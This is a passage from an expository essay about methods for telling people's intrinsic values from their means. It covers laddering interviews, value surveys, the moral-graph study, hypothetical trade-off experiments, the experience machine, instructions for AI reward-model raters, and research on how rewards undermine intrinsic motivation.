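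Language models can now conduct these interviews. In *LadderTeam* (2026), one model questions a person about a vague reaction to software, such as "Something feels off", while a second model silently evaluates each question and answer. This makes laddering much cheaper, but somebody still has to decide when to stop asking.

### Asking the counterfactual outright

Spencer Greenberg, who founded the website Clearer Thinking, asks people a question that nearly matches the definition of an intrinsic value. For the site's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018), he gave people 60 statements, such as "That I have children" or "That beautiful things continue to exist". They said whether they did not value each one, valued it but not intrinsically, or valued it intrinsically, meaning that they would still value it if they got no other benefit from it.

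Many found this difficult. Greenberg gave them a short introduction to the idea and then a three-question quiz, and asked them to define intrinsic value themselves. He excluded those who got fewer than two answers right or whose definition did not fit his, which removed about 30% of the data. Of the 215 people who remained, 77% said they valued their own happiness intrinsically.

That figure does not describe the general public, because Greenberg recruited people partly through his own Facebook page and a Facebook group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By his count, 147 of the 215 identified with the movement at least partly, and its members were less likely to fail the check. Clearer Thinking warns that self-ratings probably only correlate with people's real intrinsic values.

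In a larger study, Clearer Thinking (2019) asked 321 people in the United States how much they cared about 92 possible intrinsic values, sorted into 22 groups. Conservatives cared more about spirituality (a correlation of 0.49) and purity (0.31), and progressives cared more about diversity (0.38) and freedom (0.34). Older people cared more about truth and younger people about pleasure, both with correlations of 0.21. The result for freedom surprised some readers. Clearer Thinking suggests the wording may explain it, since the statements were about personal autonomy rather than laws. If so, the answers depend partly on how the list's writers phrased the values.

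A bigger problem is that asking whether you would still value something if you got nothing else from it excludes the benefits to you, but may not exclude the benefits to other people. A woman could truthfully say that she would value hospitals even if she never needed one, yet value them only because they cure people. Similarly, someone who wants people all around the world to believe true things, which is one of the 92 statements, may expect no benefit for herself but think that better-informed people make better decisions. Researchers would have to ask whether she would still want this if it did nobody any good, and it is hard to know how most people would understand that question.

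Some of the statements also describe things that look a lot like means, such as having privacy or not being wasteful. A person who calls not being wasteful intrinsic may value thrift for its own sake, as Allport's workman valued careful work, or may have answered the easier question of whether waste is bad. Respondents can also call everything on the list intrinsic without giving anything up, which is one reason other researchers make people trade one thing off against another.

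The method does have an advantage over laddering. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023) gives a made-up example of laddering in which a violinist is asked why he plays and, after two more questions, answers that it brings him happiness and inner peace. Most ladders could be made to end with that answer. Greenberg argues in *Value traps and how to avoid them* (2018) that people probably have several intrinsic values and that most don't know all of their own. If he is right, people may recognize intrinsic values on a long list that they would never have reached by answering "why".

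### Whether people know their reasons

Both methods rely on people being able to report why they want things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their examples, described in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, passers-by judged the quality of several items of clothing laid out in a row, and far more of them than expected chose the rightmost item. Nobody cited its position among their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered.

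In experiments on "choice blindness", a participant chooses the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then hands over the other one and asks why they chose it. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) recounts that people often explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. Researchers have found the same effect with political preferences and moral judgements.

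This evidence counts against some kinds of self-report more than others. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the clothing study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy, because sceptics have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper can know that she likes the pair of stockings on the right without knowing that its position made her like it. Similarly, a mother can know that she wants her children to do well without knowing how she came to want it. The evidence is a bigger problem for ladders, since each rung is a claim about what makes the person want the thing below it.

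There is also newer evidence that people can be good at this. In five studies, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then describe how they had chosen. The researchers inferred each person's process from their choices. The descriptions varied a lot in accuracy, but *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports that they were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

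So Alice can probably tell her assistant accurately that she pays a lot of attention to how healthy a meal is. But she might still not know whether she wants health for its own sake, so that she can keep working, or because her father died young and she is frightened.

### Answers that look good

People may also know the answer and not give it. Survey researchers use the term "social desirability" for the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good. It is a particular problem for questions about ends, because some ends are more respectable than others. Valuing admiration for its own sake is harder to admit than valuing honesty that way, so someone who does may explain that admiration helps her career. An assistant that believed her would mistake an end for a means and look for other ways to advance her career.

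Reynolds and Gutman warn that sensitive subjects often produce superficial answers, and tell interviewers to show neither approval nor surprise. They also suggest asking about other people. One man said he drank wine coolers at his friends' parties just because the drinks were there. Asked why his friends served them, he said they wanted to impress people and always had to do one better than everyone else. The interviewer's ladder ends in self-esteem. Perhaps the man was describing his own motives, but he may just have had a low opinion of his friends.

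### The moral graph

The most ambitious attempt to use such interviews for AI is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a Meaning Alignment Institute study funded by OpenAI. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each person chose one of three difficult questions and said what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. The questions came from a Christian girl asking about an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

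Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with a dear friend, you need one that is open and want one intimate enough for a proper talk. Only intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something you cherish. The chatbot asks what people pay attention to when they make such choices, often by asking for a story from their own lives. It is instructed to check that the answers are not merely instrumental, and it then writes up what is left as a "values card".

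The participants next read short stories, written by GPT-4, about a person who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for a situation, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. It scores a value higher when arrows point to it, and higher still when arrows also point to the values those arrows come from.

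People liked the process, which took them about 15 minutes. 97% ended up with a values card, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly on the graph. But Klingefjord and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot removed instrumental answers.

The one interview they publish in full is not encouraging. A Christian woman began by saying that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked her about a benefit of consulting the Bible, whether it made her more confident in her decisions, and she agreed that it did. It never asked whether she would still care about following the Bible if nothing came of it. The card it wrote for her, "Religious Adherence", lists the consequences of not following one's religious beliefs among the things ChatGPT should attend to. When she objected that she could not endorse the card for people of other religions, the chatbot assured her that it applied only to her own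 conversations and thanked her for submitting it.

The arrows also bring instrumental value back in. Participants judged that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both values serve a sense of achievement and that curiosity does so more effectively, which compares them as means. A parent may also value curiosity for its own sake, since the definition excludes only what is *merely* instrumental, but the arrow doesn't record that.

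A moral graph also records how people think a chatbot should behave, which is different from what they want in their own lives. It might be a good guide to answering the girl's question, but it would not help much with Alice's dinner. Social desirability may also have strongly influenced the participants' answers, since they were giving moral advice and voting on wisdom.

In 2024 the team had not yet trained a model on a moral graph. A proposal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, set out a plan to do so within four to six months. Edelman, Lowe and others have since broadened the work to cover institutions as well as AI systems, which they call "full-stack alignment". A commenter in the forum thread *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al* liked how the team elicits values but doubted that it would do much for AI alignment.

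Other researchers are studying whether chatbots can infer people's values from ordinary conversation. One question recorded in *AI and My Values* (2026) is about what a person does for her family, friends and health, and is meant to assess how much she values each. Like Rokeach's rankings, it measures how important these things are to her but not why.

For an assistant, the lower rungs may be the most useful part of an interview. If Alice says that she eats vegetables for her health, the assistant learns which consequence to hold fixed, and it can test her answer by offering her the healthy ice cream and seeing what she does. It doesn't have to take her word for it or settle whether health is an end for her.

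## Asking people to make hypothetical trade-offs

Economists ask people to choose between imaginary options in which more of one thing means less of another, so that nobody can call everything intrinsic. They use the term "stated preference" for a preference that someone reports or expresses in a hypothetical choice. Researchers can describe situations that nobody has faced and tell people which consequences differ between the options and which don't.

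Hypothetical trade-offs can test whether people want something only because it makes them happier. Suppose a woman wants money only for that reason. Her prediction of how happy each of two jobs would make her already includes the happiness she expects from the money, so she should never choose the better-paid job if she expects to be happier in the other one. If she does choose it, she wants something besides her own happiness. The test works even if her prediction is wrong, which matters because people often predict their feelings badly.

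### Choosing against one's own happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, ran this test on 2,699 Americans: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One of their 13 scenarios offered a job paying $80,000 a year with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, or a job paying $140,000 with odd hours and only 6 hours of sleep. Most people said both which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life. (Some versions asked about life satisfaction or feelings instead.)

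People chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time, but the exceptions mostly went one way. Among the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. When students chose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% would take the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their interests. As a check, the researchers offered them an apple or an orange, where little but enjoyment was at stake. Only 5% chose the fruit they expected to make them less happy.

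The test can show that something is more than a means to one's own happiness, but not that it is an end. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose the money than to expect it to make them happier. Money is a standard example of a means, so they probably wanted it for other things it leads to. When the students explained their choices, many mentioned their family's happiness or long-term career success.

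To find out what else people wanted, the researchers asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. They then estimated how strongly each aspect was associated with the students' choices, first leaving out the students' own happiness and then including it. The figures below show how far choice moved, on a six-point scale, when an option was rated one point better on an aspect, on a seven-point scale.

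| Aspect | Own happiness left out | Own happiness included |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of purpose | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Control over one's life | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Family's happiness | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Social status | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Health | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Own happiness | – | 0.46 |

The results for health are what we would expect if students valued it as a means to happiness. Once we know which option a student expected to make her happier, knowing which one she thought healthier doesn't help us predict her choice. The weight on social status hardly changes when happiness is included, so these students seem to have wanted status for some reason other than happiness. The results for purpose, control and family fall in between. But these are averages, and the results differ between scenarios. When students chose between sleeping and socializing, health had a weight of 0.18 even with happiness included.

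Happiness was still by far the best single predictor. It explained 38% of the variation in the students' choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%. For the choice between interests and career, however, adding them raised the figure from 24% to 37%, and the other aspects generally explained more of the remaining variation in scenarios modelled on important decisions in students' lives.

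Carelessness and weak will, which could also make people choose against their own happiness, don't seem to explain most of these results. Only 7% of the students said any such choice had been a mistake. The researchers also asked people what they would want themselves to choose. This differed from what they thought they would choose in 28% of cases, but leaving those cases out did not change the main conclusions. Asking the same people about both happiness and choice probably exaggerated the gap somewhat, since it was about a third smaller when separate groups answered the two questions.

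### Counting the same thing twice

Anyone who wants to weigh up everything people care about needs a list of those things. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, a paper that a journal published in 2014, set out a theory of what should be on it. They suppose that a person's well-being, u, depends on how much she has of various "fundamental aspects" of life, such as health, emotional states and freedoms. Rice, televisions and train rides matter only through their effects on these. If her fundamental aspects w₁, w₂ and so on change a little, her well-being changes by about

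Δu ≈ M₁Δw₁ + M₂Δw₂ + …,

where M₁ is the marginal utility of the first aspect: how much a small increase in it is worth to her, given what she already has.

This sum is right only if the list includes everything Alice wants and no two items overlap. Suppose she wants financial security only because it stops her worrying. Her security goes up by a point, which removes a point of worry, and she values that at 2. But if the list contains both financial security and freedom from worry, and she was thinking of the worry when she said how much she wanted security, the sum includes 2 for each, or 4 in total.

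Benjamin and colleagues propose detecting overlap by measuring how much people value an increase in each of two aspects separately, and then how much they value both increases together. If the two increases together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, the aspects overlap. In Alice's case, the two together are worth 2, while their separate values add up to 4.

Benjamin and colleagues had in mind questions that overlap in meaning, such as whether you are satisfied with your life and whether what you do feels worthwhile. The same test should also detect when a list includes both an end and a means to it. It would also show whether Alice had followed an instruction to hold everything else fixed. If she had, she would have valued extra security at 0, and the sums would have agreed. However, people would have to understand exactly what a joint increase means, and Benjamin and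 colleagues left the wording to later work.

Their own survey asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that differed on two to six aspects, drawn from a list of 136. The well-being of "you and your family" ranked highest, followed by the happiness of one's family, health, and being a good person who lives by one's values. Power over other people, social status, a higher income than others, and fame after death ranked at or near the bottom.

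Social status had come out as more important among the students who chose between jobs and colleges. Those students said which option would bring more status, and the researchers worked out its weight from their choices, so nobody had to pick status by name. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people in the later survey reported the preferences they would like to have. If so, when something is embarrassing to want, it is better to infer how much people want it from their choices between realistic options than to ask them to pick it from a list.

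### What people want more of

In *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They report results for 126 aspects of life. Their main estimates use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who answered enough questions to cover the whole list.

Participants first rated how much they had of each aspect over the past year, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from their own ratings. For example, someone might choose between raising her family's happiness from 58 to 62 and raising how much others honour her culture and traditions by some other amount. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points. In nearly all the choices, both options were improvements or both were losses.

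The researchers assume that, apart from random errors, a person picks the option that adds more utility, calculated as marginal utility times the size of the change. If she can hardly decide between 2 more points of health and 8 more points of excitement, a point of health is worth about four times as much to her as a point of excitement. With enough choices, the researchers can put all the aspects on one scale, and they set the average aspect to 1.

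Family, financial security and health ranked highest. To parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. The other leading aspects were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, and satisfaction with one's life only about twice. Status, helping others and global public goods ranked near the bottom, with doing one's duty 103rd and feeling generous 107th. The sample was younger and better educated than the US population, but rankings were similar across gender, income and education.

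These weights show what people want more of, which depends partly on what they already have. A person who has never gone hungry may care little about having slightly more food. Benjamin and colleagues found that people who rated their health or finances lower tended to value an extra point more. So people can easily give more weight to a means they have little of than to an end they have plenty of.

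The researchers also asked people how important each aspect was to them. The average answers correlated at 0.84 with the estimates from the choices. This supports the estimates, but it also means that half a million choices mostly reproduced a ranking by importance, and people can consider something very important even if they value it only as a means.

The results might still reflect what people are willing to admit. To check, the researchers asked participants whether someone might understate how much they wanted each aspect because admitting it would look bad. The answers explained 15% of the variation in the estimated weights, and correcting for them left the ranking mostly the same. Generosity and duty also ranked very low, which is further evidence against a strong bias toward answers that look good.

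Yet 15% corresponds to a large difference in weight. Because the model works in logarithms, it predicts that the least embarrassing aspect, your children's health, has about 15 times the weight of the most embarrassing one, how your income compares with that of the people around you. Perhaps people truly care much more about the respectable things, and Benjamin and colleagues accept that their data fit this explanation too.

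### Is financial security an end?

Benjamin and colleagues say they asked about ends, such as financial security and happiness, and not about means, such as income. Their estimates are right only if people interpret a one-point change in an aspect as a change in that aspect alone.

If someone gained a little more financial security while everything else stayed fixed, they would have the same home, food and medical care, now and in future. Their children's prospects would be no better, and they would worry exactly as much as before. It is hard to say what would have improved. Some people might still like to know that they could cope with a disaster that will never happen, but that alone seems unlikely to put financial security near the top of a list of 126 items. The more natural explanation is that people were thinking of what security would do for them.

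The same doubt applies to other leading aspects. A parent who chooses better health for her child has probably not assumed that it will leave the child no happier and no more likely to survive to adulthood. Another item on the list, "Your ability to protect your loved ones", describes a means. The survey let people tick a box if a decision made no sense, and one of the reasons it offered was that the two aspects go hand in hand. The researchers took these reasons from what people wrote in pilot tests, so some people had evidently noticed the problem. Those who did not tick the box may have solved it or may never have thought about it.

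Asking people to hold everything else fixed probably works better for narrow things than for broad ones. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* warned that this instruction is harder to follow for broad aspects, such as life satisfaction. Most people can imagine sleeping better while their social life stays the same, but it is much harder to imagine life satisfaction changing on its own, because it depends on nearly everything else.

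### Health or happiness

Researchers can also name the consequence they want people to ignore. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) had about 4,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States choose between a life in which they would feel happy but have poor physical health and one in which they would have excellent health but not feel happy. Both lives would be equally long, and neither would change over time. Other versions of the question replaced happiness with life satisfaction or with finding what one does worthwhile.

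Across the three versions, 50.4% of the British and 53.7% of the American participants chose the happy, satisfied or worthwhile life for themselves, while nearly half chose health. The share choosing well-being over health was highest in the happiness version, at 57 to 62% depending on the country and what people had read beforehand.

Some participants may have chosen health only as a means to happiness, because they doubted that an ill person could stay happy. Adler and colleagues tested this by telling a random half of the participants that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This reduced the share choosing health by about 4 percentage points in the United Kingdom and 7 in the United States, counting choices for a friend as well as for oneself. Around 40% still chose health. Even among the tenth or so who thought health mattered least for happiness,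 32% in the United Kingdom and 23% in the United States chose health.

A short text might not overturn a lifelong belief, so these figures probably understate how many people want health mainly for happiness. But most participants found the lives believable. When asked how likely it was that someone would live the happy but unhealthy life, fewer than a quarter answered below 5 out of 10. Many people therefore seem to want health for reasons other than happiness. Adler and colleagues point out that these people could value health as an end, or as a means to achieving their goals or spending time with friends. The money scenarios couldn't distinguish between these possibilities either.

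People's own health made more difference than the information did. In the United Kingdom, people in poor health were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the happy life than people in excellent health. In the United States, the difference was about 19 points. However, *What Do People Want?* found that people in worse health tended to value an extra point of health more, which supports Aristotle's view that a man values health most when he is ill. The two results may be compatible, because wanting to feel slightly better is different from giving up happiness for perfect health. People who are ill also know from experience how much happiness is possible without health.

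Another possibility is that some people just preferred the life most like their own. Healthier people tended to choose the healthy life, and happier people the happy one.

The way a trade-off is set up can also change what people prefer. In an earlier survey of 13,000 people by three of the same researchers, 59 to 69% of British participants preferred a life with high well-being to one in which family went well. This seems to contradict the later finding that family matters far more than life satisfaction, but the two surveys asked different questions. The earlier one compared whole lives, while the later one compared differences of a few points, and many of its family items concerned the health and happiness of relatives. It would be unwise to treat a single number from either survey as a measure of how much people value happiness.

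### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known hypothetical trade-off in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. While connected, you would not know that none of it was real. If you valued reality only for the experiences it brings, you should be glad to plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Many philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

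Most people do refuse. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) found that 66 of 79 first-year university students (84%) preferred reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 71% did so when Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version of the scenario.

But the refusals are not all about reality. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, for example that the machine might break down. This is some of the most direct evidence on how well people hold consequences fixed. Philosophers seem to be no better at it: in a study by Löhr (2018), 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality had either ignored part of the scenario or added something to it, compared with 39% of other people. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to some of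 Weijers's other classifications. He counted people who found the machine "scary or unnatural" as having imagined too much, but being artificial is exactly what Nozick thought was wrong with it.)

Dropping that third from Weijers's 66 leaves roughly 44 people who preferred reality, against the 13 who did not. So refusal remains common among people who seem to have understood the question.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suggested that people may refuse to enter an experience machine because they don't want to leave the life they know. In 2010 he reversed the scenario, asking students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to disconnect. If people value reality for its own sake, they should want to. Only 3 of 24 did when told that real life would be worse. This is weak evidence, because people can value reality and still not want to accept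 a worse life for it. Another version is more informative because it said only that life outside would be unlike the one they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. Smith later found that 71% chose to stay, using a more varied group and a scenario that put more emphasis on having to start again.

Attachment to the familiar therefore explains many of the refusals. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also cites risk aversion. But about 4 in 10 of his students said they would leave the only life they knew for a real one that promised to be no better. Curiosity may explain some of these choices, but a preference for reality is the obvious explanation for many.

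Weijers tried to remove the attachment in another way, by asking what a stranger called Boris should do. In a 2011 experiment, 48% thought Boris should connect to the machine. In another version, Boris had already spent time in the machine, so neither option was more familiar to him, and the figure rose to 60%. The 12-point difference was borderline statistically significant. The other 40% thought he should choose reality, although the machine's experiences were far more enjoyable. Weijers concludes that a version that reduces these biases provides no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

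That may be the right verdict on a theory about what is good for everyone, but a 60 to 40 split is quite informative about what particular people value. It suggests that a sizeable minority want something besides experiences, whereas Bernheim and colleagues' method of weighting people's feelings assumes that nobody does.

Attachment to one's present life may also not be a bias that researchers should remove. Basil Smith argued that people want to keep their existing relationships and that this may be rational. Weijers took up the suggestion in *Experience machine experiments* and later found, using a set of scenarios (2019), that for many people going home means going to the people they love. A woman who refuses to swap her husband for a perfect simulation may care a great deal about him but little about reality in general. Her attachment to the status quo would then be one of her ends. However,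 De Brigard's students chose to stay with people who were simulated, which complicates this interpretation.

### Whether people would really choose that way

All these choices were imaginary, and the best evidence on whether that matters comes from ordinary goods. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lusk and Schroeder (2004) on beef steaks of different quality. People who didn't have to pay overstated how much they would spend on steak, but the extra amount they said they would pay for a better one did not differ detectably from the extra amount people really paid. Another team studied two real-world settings and found that hypothetical choices can exaggerate how much people buy but can still give credible values if the survey is well designed. These findings are encouraging because trade-off studies need only the relative values.

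The larger surveys can't be checked against comparable real choices, though, because nobody has ever had to pay for something like a four-point improvement in their children's health. People are also known to choose the more respectable option more often in surveys than in real life. For example, people who say they would visit their family rather than save the airfare may well keep the money.

When someone's hypothetical and real choices disagree, the hypothetical one may be the better guide to their ends, because temptation and social pressure affect it less. The woman who pays for a gym and stays on the sofa might say in a survey that she would go, and that might be what she wants. But hypothetical choices do not solve the non-comparability problem. Norma, who splits money equally out of guilt, would presumably say in a survey that she would split it equally.

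### Giving the same instruction to raters

An AI developer could ask the people who compare examples of a system's behaviour to treat everything else as fixed, including what happens afterwards. If they all did so, their choices would reveal reward instead of value.

Suppose the raters are all like the Alice who eats vegetables for her health. A rater who follows the instruction compares only her enjoyment, −1 for vegetables and 2 for ice cream, and picks ice cream about 95% of the time. Now suppose that a third of the raters ignore the instruction, roughly the share of Weijers's refusers who ignored part of his scenario. They still compare totals that include later health, 5 for vegetables and 2 for ice cream, and usually pick vegetables. About 35% of all choices are then for vegetables, and a standard reward model fitted to these choices puts ice cream only 0.6 points ahead instead of 3.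 Collecting more choices from the same kind of raters would not correct this.

The instruction should work best for consequences that raters are aware of and can easily imagine away. It would work better still if it named them, because "both meals are equally healthy" is easier to follow than "everything else is equal". It could do little about consequences that raters have stopped noticing, or those that are part of what a thing means, as with financial security. It also would not make raters admit to wanting status.

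Following Adler and colleagues, developers can at least test whether the instruction makes a difference by telling a random half of the raters that a particular consequence is the same for both options and saying nothing about it to the rest. If the two groups choose differently, that consequence was part of what the raters wanted. If they choose alike, the consequence may not have mattered to them, or the raters who were told it was the same may not have believed it, so developers should also ask those raters whether they did.

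## Self-determination theory: removing rewards and comparing life goals

Researchers can also remove a consequence and watch what people do, instead of asking them to imagine it gone. Edward Deci did this with money around 1970, in experiments for his doctorate. He and Richard Ryan went on to develop self-determination theory from that work. The theory covers both enjoyable activities and life goals, and "intrinsic" means something different in each case. Neither meaning is quite what Alice's assistant needs to know. But psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments in this tradition and asked tens of thousands of people about their goals, so the results are worth examining for evidence about ends.

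### Needs and rewards

In the 1960s, most psychologists explained behaviour by outside rewards and punishments or by bodily drives such as hunger. *Beyond Reinforcement*, which Ryan wrote with two colleagues, describes findings that did not fit these explanations. Animals would endure pain or go without food for a chance to explore, and rewards sometimes disrupted the spontaneous play of primates.

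Deci and Ryan later explained such behaviour with three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the feeling that one's actions come from oneself or accord with one's values. Competence is the feeling of being effective and able to develop one's abilities. Relatedness is the feeling of caring for others and being cared for by them. Deci and Ryan consider these needs universal and hold that people suffer when the needs are unmet, much as people suffer without food.

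According to self-determination theory, people find an activity interesting in itself partly because it gives them a sense of autonomy and competence. A reward can weaken a person's sense of autonomy if she feels that someone is using money to control her, but it can also strengthen her sense of competence if she takes it as a sign that she has done well.

Deci opened his first paper, *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), by asking what happens when somebody starts paying a boy who enjoys mowing lawns to mow them. Behaviourists expected people to do more of an activity while they were paid for it, and then to drift back to their earlier level. Deci thought people who already enjoyed the activity would end up doing less of it than before.

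### The free-choice experiment

He tested this on 24 students, who each came for three sessions on different days. They used the pieces of a Soma puzzle, a set of three-dimensional shapes, to copy figures in drawings. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and secretly timed how long the students kept working on the puzzles. The students could instead read magazines or do nothing.

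In the first session, nobody mentioned money. In the second, the experimenter offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved, while the other group worked without pay. In the third, he told the paid group that there had been only enough money for one session. Neither group could now earn money from the puzzles, so Deci took the time they spent on them during the break as a measure of intrinsic motivation.

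The paid group spent roughly 4 minutes of the first break on the puzzles, 5 minutes of the second and 3 minutes of the third, according to *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a summary by the pay consultancy Zviran. Zviran reports that the unpaid group's time held steady or rose slightly, while *Beyond Reinforcement* reports that it fell, though by less than the paid group's. With so few students, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and Ryan and his colleagues concede that a leading journal would probably not publish the experiment today.

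Deci's 1971 paper contained two more experiments. In one, he paid a team of four headline writers at a student newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the pay stopped, they hardly got any faster, while an unpaid team kept improving. This is weak evidence because, as Calder and Staw (1973) point out in *The Interaction of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, half of the unpaid team dropped out, and it is unclear what speed has to do with intrinsic motivation. (Someone might write headlines quickly to get them over with.) In the other experiment, Deci replaced the money with praise. Students who were told they were doing well kept up their time on the puzzles, while those who were told nothing spent less.

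Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a better-designed experiment in 1973. They chose preschool children who liked drawing with magic markers and promised some of them a "Good Player Award", with a gold star and a red ribbon, for doing a drawing. Other children received the same award as a surprise, and a third group received nothing. When the researchers later put the markers out during free play, children who had been promised the award spent about 9% of their time with them, compared with 17% for children who had received no award and 18% for those who had received it as a surprise. Since the surprise award did not reduce the time children spent with the markers, the drop came from having agreed to draw for an award.

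A loss of interest in the activity is only one possible explanation for such results. Calder and Staw suggest that Deci's paid students were tired of the puzzles because they had worked harder on them in the previous session. The children might have seen the promised award as a bribe, or as a sign that adults didn't think drawing was enough fun to do without one.

A later experiment by Deci also complicates his interpretation. Students who were paid before the break spent more time on the puzzles, although the money should have been even more on their minds. He suggested that they felt overpaid and kept working to make up for it. If he was right, time spent on the puzzles during the break measures a sense of fairness as well as interest.

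Researchers have since used the effect to test whether people were doing something for its own sake to begin with. *Beyond Reinforcement* describes a 2008 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello of toddlers about 20 months old. Nearly 90% of the time, the toddlers tried to help an adult who had dropped something or couldn't reach it. Some then received a toy for helping, some received praise and some got no response. When the children later had a chance to help without a reward, those who had received toys helped less than the others. If the toddlers had helped only because they hoped to get something, a toy should not have made them less helpful than no response. But the study doesn't show whether they wanted the adult to have the object back or just enjoyed fetching things.

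### How large the effect is

Psychologists call the loss of interest after a reward the undermining effect, and they have argued about it for decades. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of about a hundred studies and concluded that the effect was minimal. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan's *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Cameron and Pierce also considered it largely unimportant for educational policy. In 1996 Cameron and Robert Eisenberger called it a myth.

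Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) responded with an analysis of 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. They reported that Cameron and her colleagues had used some wrong numbers and misclassified some studies. They also excluded dull tasks from their main analysis, reasonably arguing that a reward cannot undermine interest if there was none to begin with.

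Deci and his colleagues' analysis separates rewards for working on a task, for finishing it and for doing it well. They expected all three to feel controlling, but thought that a reward for doing well would do less harm because people also learn from it that they are good at the task. They predicted that rewards would do no harm if people did not expect them or would get them anyway.

*When Do Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Intrinsic Motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) repeated the analysis with 142 randomized laboratory experiments. The table compares the two analyses. Each figure is the difference in interest between people who received the reward and people who did not, in standard deviations (d). Negative figures mean the reward reduced interest.

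| Reward | Free time on task, 1999 | Free time on task, 2023 | Rated interest, 1999 | Rated interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| For finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | no clear effect |
| For doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | no clear effect | 0.11 |
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Lehtivuori found that tangible rewards, such as money and prizes, had an overall effect of −0.39 on free time. Unexpected rewards (−0.04) and rewards that did not depend on the task (0.10) had no detectable effect, as Deci and Ryan had predicted.

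An effect of −0.40 is far from trivial, but it is little help in predicting how any one person will behave. If the times follow a bell curve, then in about 61% of random pairs of one rewarded and one unrewarded person, the rewarded person would spend less time on the task.

The two analyses also probably share many experiments, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lehtivuori used only published, peer-reviewed articles, so experiments that found no effect may be missing. Finding the effect in large new experiments, with the method of analysis fixed in advance, would be much more convincing. Still, missing studies alone can't easily explain the pattern across types of reward, because journals that preferred striking results would have had no obvious reason to prefer findings of harm from promised rewards and benefits from praise.

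Evidence from workplaces is much less clear. Lehtivuori combined 42 samples of employees and found almost no link between performance-based pay and how intrinsically motivated people said they were (a correlation of 0.05), though results varied greatly between studies. Where employees saw this pay more as control than as feedback, the correlation was −0.10. Base salary had a correlation of 0.19 with intrinsic motivation.

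Fang, Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, a sceptical article for pay professionals, argue that the laboratory findings do not carry over to jobs. Two of them had studied white-collar employees at eight Taiwanese companies and found that those with stronger performance pay were more interested in their work. Part of the explanation may be that people who like performance pay seek jobs that offer it, while people who dislike it go elsewhere. Such sorting is plausible and would make the undermining effect rarer in practice. But it also means that researchers cannot learn how pay affected anyone's motives by comparing employees; they need to assign the rewards at random.

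Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, describe research on learning as also divided, with some studies finding that rewards increase students' motivation and others that they undermine it. The evidence best supports the claim that promised rewards can reduce how much people do an activity afterwards, at least in laboratories and in the short term. Rewards don't always have this effect, as half of the table's last row and most of the evidence from workplaces show.

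### Why behaviour and ratings disagree

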